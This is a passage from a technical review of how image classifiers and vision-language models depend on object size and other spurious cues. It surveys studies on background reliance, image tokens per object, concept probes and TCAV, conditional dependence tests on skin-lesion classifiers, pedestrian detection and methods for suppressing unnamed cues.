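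The researchers then erased the objects, filled the holes with generated background, and tested ConvNeXt-Base, a convolutional classifier, on the edited images. It recognised the erased object's class more often for classes with small, off-centre objects, although the correlation was weak. Fatima and colleagues interpret this as greater reliance on the background for such classes. Part of the correlation could arise simply because erasing a large object, such as a toyshop, removes more of the photograph than erasing a small one, such as a balance beam in a gymnasium.

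### Accuracy on small objects with familiar and unfamiliar backgrounds

For the main experiment, they cropped each object to its box and resized the crop to 56, 84 or 112 pixels a side (6%, 14% or 25% of the image's area). They pasted it in the centre or the top right corner of its own emptied background or one from a random image. The table gives accuracies for objects in the centre. Hiera and MViTv2 are transformers, and CoAtNet combines a transformer with convolutional layers.

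| Network | Ordinary images | Own background, 112 px | Own background, 56 px | Random background, 112 px | Random background, 56 px |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Base | 85.9% | 79.8% | 59.6% | 67.4% | 20.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 80.2% | 72.4% | 45.8% | 55.9% | 11.8% |
| CoAtNet | 83.6% | 72.7% | 40.8% | 45.5% | 5.3% |
| Hiera | 84.5% | 74.1% | 49.5% | 47.3% | 4.6% |
| MViTv2 | 83.8% | 70.5% | 41.4% | 48.0% | 5.4% |

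Size affected accuracy more than location did. Shrinking an object from 112 to 56 pixels lowered accuracy by at least 20 percentage points in every network, while moving it to the corner lowered accuracy by at most about 16.

The background accounts for much of the loss in accuracy. A random background lowered ConvNeXt-Base's accuracy by 12 points when the object was 112 pixels wide and by 39 points when it was 56 pixels wide. A second version of the test placed ten kinds of animal, mostly dog breeds, on backgrounds that the classifier strongly associated with other classes, such as "snorkel" or "bobsled". ResNet-50 recognised 35.6% of the animals when they were 112 pixels wide and centred, 6.4% when they were 56 pixels wide and centred, and none when they were 56 pixels wide and in the corner. These results suggest that evidence from the rest of the image often outweighs a small object,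 as it would if the output favoured whatever covered more area.

When Fatima and colleagues trained the ResNet-50 further on equal numbers of images for each object size, location and kind of background, its accuracy on 56-pixel objects in the centre of random backgrounds rose from 11.8% to 54.6%. More than half of these objects therefore had enough pixels to be recognised, so many of the earlier failures were not due to a shortage of pixels. Some of the gain may be specific to the test, because the network could have learned to detect the edges of a pasted rectangle.

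The extra training changed the whole network, so it does not show whether the errors on small objects came from the original representation or the original output layer. Retraining only the last layer of the original network on the balanced images could separate the two. If accuracy on small objects rose almost as much as it did when the whole network was trained, the earlier layers must already have represented those objects well enough. The researchers did retrain the last layer in this way, but only after they had further trained the whole network. Accuracy on the hardest images, those with 56- and 84-pixel objects on random backgrounds, then rose only from 57.6% to 59.8%.

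Cutting out boxes also complicates the comparison, because a box contains some of the object's original surroundings. When the researchers cut along outlines from a segmentation model instead, ResNet-50's accuracy on 112-pixel objects in the centre of random backgrounds fell from 55.9% to 31.3%. They attribute the drop to inaccurate outlines, especially around thin objects such as insects, but removing the familiar surroundings inside the box may also have contributed.

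### Image tokens per object in vision-language models

A vision-language model (VLM) answers questions about images in words. It first converts the image into a limited number of tokens, so a small object in a large image may have less than one token to itself. Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026), in *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe*, measure this with

S = (m × s) / t

where m is the side of the target object in pixels, s is the factor by which the image is rescaled before the model receives it, and t is the side of the square of pixels that one token covers. For a target that is not square, m is the square root of its area. In one drawing, 11,236 pixels wide, the target symbol has a side of 74 pixels. Fitting the whole drawing into 2,500 tokens shrinks the symbol to about 13 pixels. With 32-pixel tokens, S is 13/32, or 0.4.

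To find out how large S has to be, the researchers drew images 1,024 pixels wide, each with eight copies of a target symbol and eight other symbols. The targets ranged from 8 to 64 pixels, with six images for each size. The model received a picture of the target and had to list the centre of every copy. A copy counted as found if a listed point lay within half a target's width of its centre. The researchers then fitted a curve to the recall and read off the value of S at which the curve reached one half. The last column gives that value in pixels.

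| Model | S at half recall | Token side in these images | Target side at half recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 1.28 | 64 pixels | 82 pixels |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.54 | 32 pixels | 17 pixels |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.35 | 28 pixels | 10 pixels |
| Gemma 4 | 0.31 | 61 pixels | 19 pixels |

A lower S does not always mean that a model can find smaller objects. Gemma 4 needs fewer tokens per target than Qwen3-VL but slightly more pixels, because each of its tokens covers a larger area.

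The Gemini 2.5 value of 1.28 is very uncertain (interval 0.79 to 4.04). It appears to lie beyond the sizes tested, because the largest targets were only about one of the model's tokens wide. The values for four newer models are extrapolations below the smallest size tested: 0.05 for GPT-5.4, 0.21 for GPT-5.6, 0.24 for Gemini 3.8 and 0.28 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. These models still found about half or more of the smallest targets, so the experiment did not include targets small enough to make them fail.

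Recall in this test also depends on how accurately a model can point. When Shi and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 for the position of a single black dot, it was off by 24 to 203 pixels, while the newer models were off by about one pixel. They calculate that a model that can identify only which token contains a target has at most a πS²/4 chance of placing a point close enough, for S up to 1. Even if it recognised every target, such a model would score at most 20% at S = 0.5 and would need an S of about 0.8 to reach 50% recall. Much of Gemini 2.5's poor result could therefore be a failure to locate targets rather than to recognise them.

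The best evidence that a shortage of tokens limits recognition of small objects comes from Gemini 3.8, which allows the number of tokens to be changed while the pixels stay fixed. Its recall of 8-pixel targets was 0.44 with about 257 tokens per image, 0.54 with about 1,090 and 0.71 with about 2,210. Shi and colleagues also enlarged the images to twice their width, which adds tokens but no detail. GPT-5.6's recall of 8-pixel targets rose from 0.65 to 0.83, so it too had been short of tokens. Claude Sonnet 5.5's recall went from 0.65 to 0.62, so something else was limiting it.

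How many tokens are enough also depends on training. Gemini 4 receives the same 1,090 tokens per image as Gemini 3.8, but the S it needs for both recall and precision to reach 0.9 is 0.29 instead of 0.76. (Precision is the share of the reported points that are correct.)

Crowding can lower recall even when every object has enough tokens. At S = 1.25, Qwen3-VL found every target when there were two but only 22% when there were 96. Distant people often appear in busy scenes, so a comparison between near and distant pedestrians should also match the number of objects in the image.

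*CIVET* (Rizzoli, Alghisi et al., 2025), a simpler test, also found that size matters for somewhat older models. It showed four VLMs and CLIP single objects, either drawn shapes or animals cut from photographs, and asked about properties such as shape and colour. For every model, halving an object's width and height lowered accuracy in most cases. Enlarging the whole image from 336 to 672 pixels, which leaves the object's relative size unchanged, improved the VLMs' accuracy but hardly affected CLIP, which always shrinks its input to 336 pixels. This too is consistent with a shortage of tokens, although the researchers acknowledge that two object sizes are too few to establish how accuracy depends on size.

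Rizzoli and colleagues also asked models which of two objects was larger, or whether they were the same size. The best model, Qwen2-VL, reached 54%, compared with 33% for guessing. A model's answers about size therefore can't replace fitting a probe, because its activations may carry information about size that its answers don't reflect.

### Small parts that one readout finds and another misses

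Some failures on small objects arise after the network has represented the objects. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) compared CLIP with LLaVA, a family of VLMs that connect CLIP's image encoder to a language model. They gave each model the locations of 2,840 parts of animals and people, such as a cat's eye or a horse's leg, and tested how well it could identify them.

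For LLaVA, they took the model's internal representation of each patch of the part, calculated which words it pointed to most strongly, and noted the rank r of the part's name. The score was

1 − log(r) / log(number of tokens in the vocabulary)

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a name ranked tenth scores 0.78. Each part received the score of its highest-scoring patch. For CLIP, the researchers restricted the encoder's final summary of the image to the part's region and ranked words by their similarity to that summary.

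Takishita and colleagues then sorted the parts into four groups by size. CLIP's scores generally rose with size, as with cats' eyes, dogs' paws and horses' legs, but stayed level for cows' heads. LLaVA's scores barely changed. Since both models use the same kind of image encoder, the encoder's output seems to contain information about small parts that CLIP's usual way of comparing images with text fails to extract. The researchers mainly blame CLIP's text encoder.

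LLaVA's language model might instead have identified small parts from the surrounding patches. The researchers tested for this in general by preventing each part's patches from drawing on other patches inside the language model. Overall scores fell only slightly, so the encoder had already supplied most of the information, but the researchers did not report results separately for small parts. When they blocked the exchange between patches in the encoder instead, the language model recovered much of the missing information, so it can fill such gaps.

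The result applies to small parts of fairly large objects, because the animal or person covered at least 20% of the picture in every image used. LLaVA's scores were also close to the maximum, which leaves little room for an effect of size. Still, a vector for "paw" in CLIP's encoder could work equally well at every size even if CLIP's own answers got worse for small paws.

### A score that adds up error over the whole image

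The diffusion classifier, which uses an image generator to choose between captions, is the clearest example of a model whose output favours area. It adds noise to an image, has the generator predict the noise once for each caption, and selects the caption with the smallest total error. In *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?*, Fathi, Ayar and colleagues (2026) tested one based on Stable Diffusion 2 on images of two to five objects, one noticeably larger than the rest. Their baseline, an OpenCLIP model with the same text encoder, compares the image and the caption directly.

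Each test paired a correct caption with a wrong one that misnamed one object. In the easier condition, the correct caption named the largest object first and the wrong one misnamed it. In the harder condition, the largest object came last and the wrong caption misnamed a smaller object, so size and word order favoured the wrong answer.

| Classifier | Cues favour the correct caption | Cues favour the wrong caption |
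|---|---|---|
| Diffusion classifier | 0.953 | 0.585 |
| OpenCLIP | 0.997 | 0.768 |

With two captions to choose from, guessing would give 0.5, so the diffusion classifier did little better than chance when the cues conflicted.

An invented example shows how a sum can have this effect. Suppose a wrong name raises the error by 0.3 in every cell of the misnamed object. The total error rises by 30 if the object covers 100 cells, but by only 1.2 if it covers 4. If the wrong caption also happens to lower the error on a neighbouring 100-cell object by 0.02 per cell, that object's error falls by 2. This outweighs the 4-cell object's rise of 1.2, so the classifier chooses the wrong caption. Averaging the error within each object first would avoid this, because the rise of 0.3 would outweigh the fall of 0.02.

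Fathi and colleagues attribute the drop to area rather than word order. They found that the largest object's share of the error was nearly the same whether the caption named it first or last. This supports their explanation but does not prove it, because a larger region has more total error even if the error per pixel is uniform. The two conditions also differ in word order and the size of the misnamed object. Testing the two missing combinations, such as naming the largest object first and misnaming a small one, would separate the effects. OpenCLIP does not add up pixel errors and still lost 23 points, so an output can also become biased towards large objects in other ways.

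A concept probe applied at each position of the generator's activations might well find small objects as easily as large ones. That result would correctly describe the representation but would be misleading as a prediction of what the classifier does.

### Distance and age among pedestrians

A pedestrian's size in an image depends on age as well as distance. In the Grenoble example, an adult 50 metres away is 28.8 pixels tall, while a one-metre child at the same distance is 16.5 pixels tall. If a detector misses more children than adults at 50 metres, the children's smaller size in the image could explain the whole difference.

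A researcher could test this by comparing people of equal height in pixels, such as the child at 28.6 metres and the adult at 50 metres. Any remaining difference would have to come from something else, such as body proportions or a lack of children in the training data. The comparison at equal distance is still the relevant one for safety, because the car needs the same distance to brake for either person.

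Concept vectors could then help locate the problem. Suppose the detector misses children who are 16 pixels tall. If a vector for "leg" fitted on adults of ordinary size still detects the children's legs, the fault would lie in the later layers or the final score. If that vector fails but one fitted on 16-pixel adults succeeds, the network represents legs differently at that size. If both fail on the children but the second works on other 16-pixel adults, the difficulty is specific to children. If no vector detects legs on anyone 16 pixels tall, the researcher should repeat the test in an earlier layer and at a higher resolution before concluding anything about how the network represents legs.

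## Testing whether a prediction relies on size or another spurious cue

A probe can find information in a layer that the rest of the network never uses. Suppose a detector's score is a weighted sum of 2,048 pooled activations, w · φ(x). Changing the activations in a direction perpendicular to w does not change the score, and there are 2,047 independent directions like this. A probe could read size perfectly along one of them even if size had no effect on the score.

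A correlation between size and the output does not show that the network uses size, either. Reimers, Runge and Denzler demonstrated this in *Determining the Relevance of Features for Deep Neural Networks* with a network small enough to inspect. It had to distinguish noisy images of a box from noisy images of a cross. Seven patterns, each three pixels by two, occurred in every box and in no cross. The network had a single filter of that size followed by max pooling, so it could use only one pattern, and the researchers could tell which by looking at the filter. It classified every test image correctly. The presence of each pattern, including the six that the network did not use, explained at least 97.8% of the variance in the output.

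### TCAV scores for a size direction

The TCAV score depends on the later layers as well as the probed one, so it comes closer to measuring whether the network uses a concept. It also works with a vector fitted to size by regression. A score of 0.8 for "albatross" would then mean that a small step towards "larger" raises the albatross output for 80% of albatross photographs. Any confounding in the vector also affects the score. For example, a step towards "larger" may also be a step towards less sky.

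Scores for the same concept and class can also differ between layers. Nicolson and colleagues report a mean consistency of 0.841 on Elements and 0.868 on ImageNet, and some cases in which scores from different layers contradict each other.

TCAV scores from two layers can contradict each other even when there is no error in the fit. In a made-up network, a first-layer unit, u, equals the object's size, and the next layer computes max(0, u − 2), which is also the output. Of 100 images in the class, 30 show objects of size 3 and 70 show objects of size 1. In the first layer, a small increase in u raises the output only for the 30 large objects, so the TCAV score is 0.3. In the next layer, increasing the unit's value raises the output for every image, so the score is 1. The first score suggests that size usually does not help the class, while the second suggests that it always does.

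The discrepancy arises because the derivative measures the effect of only a tiny step. Increasing u from 1 to 3 raises the output from 0 to 1, but the derivative at u = 1 does not capture this. A researcher should therefore compute the score in several layers and, if the scores differ, test a change as large as the differences in object size between real images.

### Removing or shifting the size direction

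One such change gives every image the same size reading. If u is now the size direction, scaled to length 1, and μ is the average of the activations over many images, the edited activations are

φ′(x) = φ(x) − [(φ(x) − μ) · u] u

The researcher passes φ′(x) through the remaining layers and compares the new output with the original. If they differ, the prediction depends on whatever u represents, which may include more than size.

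The table applies the formula to case A of the two-unit example, where the first unit responds to legs and the second to size. The output equals the first unit, so this network does not use size. The correct direction for size is (0, 1), but a confounded fit might return (1, 1) if the legs in the training images tended to be large.

| Object | Original activations | After removing (0, 1) | After removing (1, 1) |
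|---|---|---|---|
| Small leg | (2, 1) | (2, 2) | (2, 1) |
| Large leg | (2, 3) | (2, 2) | (1, 2) |
| Small other object | (0, 1) | (0, 2) | (1, 2) |
| Large other object | (0, 3) | (0, 2) | (0, 3) |

Removing (0, 1) leaves every output unchanged, as it should. Removing (1, 1) halves the output for large legs and makes them indistinguishable from small objects of another kind. A researcher who saw only the outputs might conclude that the network relied on size, when the edit had actually damaged the representation of legs. *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in predictive modelling* (2021) similarly warns that data-cleaning methods risk removing the signal of interest along with the confounder.

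To help detect this damage, the researcher can check whether an independently fitted "leg" probe still works on the edited activations. The researcher can also remove random directions that account for as much variance as the size direction. If removing them changes the output just as much, the effect is not specific to size.

Shifting the activations is gentler than removing a direction. With pairs of images that differ only in size, the researcher can compute the average change Δ and measure

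h(φ(x) + Δ) − h(φ(x))

In case A, the shift changes the score only if the output gives weight to the second unit. If good pairs are available, though, the most direct test is to run the network on both images in a pair and compare the outputs, which requires no size vector. The shift is then useful mainly for finding which part of the activations produces the effect.

### Whether the output varies with size once the label is fixed

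Reimers and colleagues designed a test for cases where a researcher can neither edit the images convincingly nor access the network's layers. It requires only a measurement of the feature being tested, the true label and the network's output for each image. If the output varies with the feature among images with the same label, they conclude that the network uses the feature.

The test relies on Reichenbach's common cause principle, which says that when two quantities are statistically dependent, either one causes the other or something else causes both. The output cannot cause the feature, because the network computes the output from an existing image. In the causal model, only the true label can cause both, so any dependence that remains once the label is fixed must run from the feature to the output. In the box-and-cross example, the test identified the pattern in the filter and found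 no significant dependence on the other six features (p-values from 0.384 to 0.980).

For a categorical label, the simplest version of the test has four steps.

1. Measure the feature X in every image and record the output Ŷ.
2. Within each label Y, subtract the average: X − E(X | Y) and Ŷ − E(Ŷ | Y).
3. Compute the share of the variance in the second remainder that the first explains.
4. Shuffle the values a thousand times and repeat step 3 each time. The dependence is significant if the real value exceeds 99% of the shuffled ones.

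For example, suppose a detector for legs is tested on four images. The two with legs show objects of size 0.4 and 0.6, and both score 0.8. The two without legs show objects of size 0.1 and 0.3, and both score 0.2. Size and score have a correlation of 0.83, but after subtracting each group's average, the scores do not vary at all. If the scores were instead 0.7 and 0.9 with legs and 0.1 and 0.3 without, the remaining differences in size and score would be perfectly correlated. A real test would need more than four images.

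Reimers, Runge and Denzler applied a nonlinear version of the test to object area and position in MS COCO, with a significance threshold of 0.001. Area was relevant for 73 of the 80 classes in the ML-GCN classifier and 69 in SRN. Vertical position was relevant for 51 and 54 classes respectively, and horizontal position for only 10 and 16. The seven classes for which area was not significant in ML-GCN were sheep, elephant, bear, giraffe, kite, toaster and hairdryer. The researchers suggest that the network may recognise toasters and hairdryers by their context, because each appears in fewer than 75 images. With so few images, the test could also have missed a real effect.

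These results show that the score for "sheep" or "car" depends on how large the sheep or car is, but not that the classifiers use size as evidence for a class. An absent object has an area of zero, so all the variation in area comes from images that contain the object. The score would also depend on size if small objects were harder to recognise. Testing whether size is a cue requires images without the object. If the "leg" score rises with the size of a lamp post in images without legs, the detector is using size itself as evidence for legs.

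The test also makes the strong assumption that the label is the only common cause of the feature and the output. Among photographs that all contain legs, the small legs may appear mostly in crowded streets. A detector that responds to crowds but not to size would then fail the test. *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in predictive modelling* calls it tempting to equate confounding bias with this kind of conditional dependence, but cautions that evaluating it properly is not straightforward.

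### Results on skin-lesion classifiers

Reimers, Penzel and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional dependence tests reveal the usage of ABCD rule features*, applied the method to networks that classify photographs of skin lesions. Nine networks recognised melanoma and six recognised seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth. An ensemble of five more networks gave a separate score for each of eight conditions, for 23 outputs in all. Most of the tests used HAM10000, a collection of 10,015 images.

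The researchers used three dependence tests and counted a feature as used if at least two found a dependence. The first, partial correlation, described above, detects only linear relations. The second checks whether a decision tree can predict one variable from the other. The third, HSIC, computes a correlation after a nonlinear transformation.

They first tried four features that should be nearly useless for diagnosis, such as the angle of the lesion in the photograph and the image's number in the archive. The majority vote flagged these in 3 of 92 cases according to the paper's table, or 2 according to its text. This low false-alarm rate makes the positive results for other features more credible. The next table shows how many outputs used each of those features.

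| Feature | Melanoma networks (9) | Keratosis networks (6) | Ensemble outputs (8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetry of the lesion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Shape of its border | 9 | 0 | 6 |
| Number of colours in it | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Patient's age | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| Patient's sex | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Skin colour | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Coloured patches beside it | 9 | 5 | 8 |

Dermatologists use asymmetry, border and colour to recognise melanoma. The patches are the clearest spurious cue because every image that contains them shows a harmless lesion. They come mainly from one study of moles in children.

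The results depend on the test. Partial correlation found that 4 of the 23 outputs depend on the number of different structures inside the lesion, which dermatologists also count, while HSIC found that 20 do. Reimers and colleagues take this as a sign that many structures make a lesion harder to classify without favouring any one diagnosis.

The results can also depend on the images and the classifier. Reimers, Runge and Denzler had earlier tested a related classifier on a different set of lesions and found the reverse pattern for symmetry, which mattered for keratosis (p = 0.022) but not for melanoma (p = 0.632). A single result from this method is therefore weak evidence, especially when it is negative.

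Neither study tested lesion size. The border measure is 4πA/P² for a lesion of area A and perimeter P, which equals 1 for a circle of any size. A researcher could run the same test on the lesion's area.

### Size as a cue for distance and for the scene

Vision-language models can often judge distance from size alone, because near objects usually look larger than distant ones in photographs. In *Why Far Looks Up*, Min, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do this by rendering a tunnel with two objects, each a cube or a sphere, with one farther from the camera. The far object's size rose from 0.1 to 0.3 in ten equal steps, while the near object shrank so that their sizes always added up to 0.4. At 0.1, the far object looked smaller than the near one, as in most photographs, but at 0.3 it was large enough to look larger despite being farther away.

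For each image, the model answered four yes-or-no questions about which object was closer or farther. Its score was the probability it gave to the correct answer, counting only "yes" and "no", so guessing would give 0.5. The size-bias gap is the score at s₁ = 0.1 minus the score at s₁ = 0.3. In the table, "2M" marks models further trained on two million examples of spatial questions.

| Model | Mean score | Far object small | Far object large | Size-bias gap |
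|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-7B | 0.589 | 0.609 | 0.553 | 0.057 |
| Molmo-7B, 2M | 0.801 | 0.888 | 0.643 | 0.246 |
| NVILA-Lite-2B | 0.515 | 0.530 | 0.487 | 0.043 |
| NVILA-Lite-2B, 2M | 0.828 | 0.895 | 0.689 | 0.207 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 2M | 0.522 | 0.528 | 0.509 | 0.018 |
| RoboRefer-2B | 0.804 | 0.804 | 0.743 | 0.061 |

Training raised Molmo's mean score from 0.589 to 0.801 but also widened its gap from 0.057 to 0.246. Min and colleagues conclude that training often increases reliance on size even as it improves accuracy. Molmo's score also rose when size was misleading, from 0.553 to 0.643, so the larger gap does not mean it got worse in those cases. A model that guesses has no gap, so Qwen's small gap is not evidence of robustness. RoboRefer, which has the same base model as NVILA but far more spatial training, has both a high score and a small gap.

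Molmo and NVILA did best when the far object was smallest, which rules out the explanation that they simply had trouble recognising small, distant objects. But the sizes of the near and far objects changed together, so the experiment cannot show whether the models responded to the near object's size, the far object's size or the ratio between them.

The researchers studied the height of objects in the image more extensively, because distant objects on the ground also tend to appear higher up. They asked about the same two objects in both orders and recorded how the model's internal activations changed when the order was swapped. Averaging these changes gives a direction for each relation, such as "above" or "far", and a score for how much height and distance overlap:

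¼ [cos(above, far) + cos(below, close) − cos(above, close) − cos(below, far)]

The overlap score is 0 when vertical position and closeness are unrelated. It was 0.550 for NVILA after training on two million examples and 0.362 for RoboRefer. On photographs in which the farther object was lower in the image, NVILA answered 41.1% of the distance questions correctly and RoboRefer answered 59.7%. A low score does not guarantee accuracy, since the original Molmo scored 0.279 but answered only 34.9% correctly. The same formula with "larger" and "smaller" in place of "below" and "above" would measure the overlap between size and closeness, which the paper does not report.

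Some larger models depend less on height. GPT-5.2's accuracy in the tunnel was 12 percentage points higher when height agreed with distance than when the two conflicted, but this gap shrank to about 6 points when the model reasoned before answering. These figures do not measure the effect of object size.

Object size can also confound studies of other factors. In *Contextual Inference from Single Objects in Vision-Language Models*, Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2026) tested whether a model can infer a scene from one object, such as a kitchen from a stove. They showed the models 2,392 objects from photographs of eight kinds of scene, each both in its scene and alone on a grey background. They calculated the cosine similarity between the activations of the object's patches in the two versions. In both models tested, LLaVA and InternVL, the similarity was higher when the model identified the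 scene correctly.

A large object covers more patches, so its average similarity is more reliable, and it may also be easier to recognise. The researchers therefore used logistic regression to predict correct answers from similarity and object size together. The table shows how much the log-odds of a correct answer increase when each predictor increases by one standard deviation.

| Model and task | Similarity | Object size |
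|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, kind of scene | 0.487 | 0.385 |
| LLaVA, indoors or outdoors | 1.017 | 1.344 |
| LLaVA, name of the object | 0.728 | −0.373 |
| InternVL, kind of scene | 0.465 | 0.443 |
| InternVL, indoors or outdoors | 0.567 | 0.916 |
| InternVL, name of the object | 0.910 | 0.161 |

Similarity remained a significant predictor in all six cases. For LLaVA and the kind of scene, an increase of one standard deviation in similarity multiplied the odds of a correct answer by e^0.487, or about 1.6. Size may still account for part of this effect. Patches in the middle of a large object are far from the background, so removing the background may change them less, and a single linear term for size might not fully capture that.

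Size strongly affects accuracy on the indoor-or-outdoor question, possibly because the models use large objects as a cue for outdoor scenes. The regression cannot test this because it predicts whether an answer is correct, not which answer the model gives. If the models did use size this way, accuracy would rise with object size for outdoor scenes and fall for indoor ones, but Vilas and colleagues do not report the two groups separately.

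### Finding and suppressing unnamed cues

All of these tests start with a cue that someone already suspects. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026) searches for cues that nobody has named. The method takes a trained classifier and held-out images with ordinary class labels, and applies the following steps to each class.

1. Cut patches from the images that the classifier assigns to the class and resize them.
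2. Decompose the patches' activations into a small number of concept vectors, using only non-negative amounts of each.
3. Take the images that the classifier gets wrong and change their activations by one gradient step towards the correct answer, without changing the network.
4. Record which concepts appear or disappear as a result.

An image of a waterbird already contains a waterbird, so if the classifier misses it, the image probably lacks a spurious cue the classifier relies on, such as water. The gradient step should then add "water". When the classifier mistakes a landbird for a waterbird, the step should remove "water". A concept's bias score is the average of the net share of missed images to which the step adds the concept and the net share of false alarms from which it removes the concept. If the step adds "water" to 70% of the missed waterbirds and removes it from 50% of the false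 alarms, the score is 0.6. The researchers treat scores above 0.55 as signs of a spurious cue.

Small objects could violate the assumption behind the method. The classifier may miss a small waterbird because it barely responds to the bird, and the step would then add "bird" instead of "water". The threshold partly protects against this error, because a concept that appears in every missed image but never disappears from a false alarm scores only 0.5.

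The main test used Waterbirds, a dataset in which 95% of the training images show waterbirds on water or landbirds on land. In a ResNet-18, background filled on average more than 80% of the most typical patches for concepts that scored above 0.55. In CelebA, a set of portraits, the classifier had to recognise blond hair, and gender was the known spurious cue. The concepts found there had an average correlation of only 0.163 with gender, compared with 0.124 for the other concepts.

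Vitry and colleagues then suppressed the highest-scoring concepts while the network ran, without retraining it. They measured accuracy on the worst group, the combination of class and cue on which the classifier does worst. Suppression raised this accuracy by up to 17.9 percentage points on Waterbirds and up to 10.4 points on CelebA. The CelebA concepts influenced the classifier's errors, but the gain does not show that they represent gender.

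The method is probably better suited to finding backgrounds than object size, because a background has its own patches, while cutting out and enlarging a patch discards the object's relative size in the original image.

Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, look for cues in the connections between a vision transformer's layers. Their input is a trained transformer and a large set of images. They train a second model, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce part of each layer's computation using a few active features at a time, such as "wheels" or "grid". The strength of the connection from feature s to feature t is

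(share of cases in which both are active) × (weight from s to t)

A weight of 5 between features that are active together 1% of the time gives a strength of 0.05, while a weight of 0.5 between features that are active together 40% of the time gives a strength of 0.2. The researchers search the resulting graph, called a concept circuit, for shortcuts by comparing the strength of the connections with how often the features occur together. For a single image, they trace which features contributed to the prediction and can then suppress the spurious ones.

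To test whether the circuits matter, researchers replaced each of the ten most important features for a class with its average value and measured accuracy on 50 ImageNet classes.

| Network | Before | Ten important features suppressed | Random features suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| DINO | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Supervised transformer | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.66 |

If accuracy falls when features are suppressed, those features influence the predictions, but the fall does not show which of them are spurious. Suppressing useful features, such as "wheels" for a bus, would also lower accuracy. Chen and colleagues report that suppressing spurious features outperformed existing methods by 11.0% on Waterbirds. Because the baseline is other methods rather than the unmodified network, this figure cannot be compared with the gradient method's 17.9 points.

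Several strong pretrained models have shown no clear reliance on the background in Waterbirds. A search that ranks concepts will still put one first even when the network has no background bias, so a researcher should measure accuracy on each combination of bird and background before suppressing anything. Vitry and colleagues checked networks trained on coloured digits without a spurious cue and found no bias score above 0.7, but scores between 0.55 and 0.7 could still be false alarms.

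### When size is legitimate evidence

A proven dependence on size can be legitimate. *The Skincare project, an interactive deep learning system for differential diagnosis* (2020) describes a common rule for recognising melanoma that counts a diameter of more than 6 mm as a warning sign. An extended version of the rule also considers whether the lesion has grown. A classifier that ignored size would discard information that dermatologists use.

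The rule concerns physical size, but a network that doesn't know the scale of a photograph receives only the lesion's relative size. A 6 mm lesion spans 60% of a photograph that covers 10 mm of skin and 30% of one that covers 20 mm. If doctors tend to take closer photographs of suspicious lesions, a network could learn to associate cancer with lesions that fill more of the photograph. This association would be a bias because it reflects the doctors' suspicion, and it would fail in a clinic that photographs every lesion from the same distance.

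Whether size is legitimate evidence also depends on the network's task. A pedestrian's height in the image is useful for estimating how far away the person is, and so for deciding when to brake, but it should not affect whether the detector counts the person as a pedestrian. In the tunnel experiment, size was useless even for judging distance, because the researchers varied it independently of depth. On a real road, adults differ much less in height than in distance, so a model that ignored size would probably judge distance less well.

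For the skin classifier, a researcher could separate the two uses of size by varying the magnification and the lesion's physical size independently. Photographing the same lesion from several distances, and giving the network the scale each time, should not change the diagnosis. Enlarging the lesion from 4 mm to 8 mm at a fixed magnification may legitimately change it.
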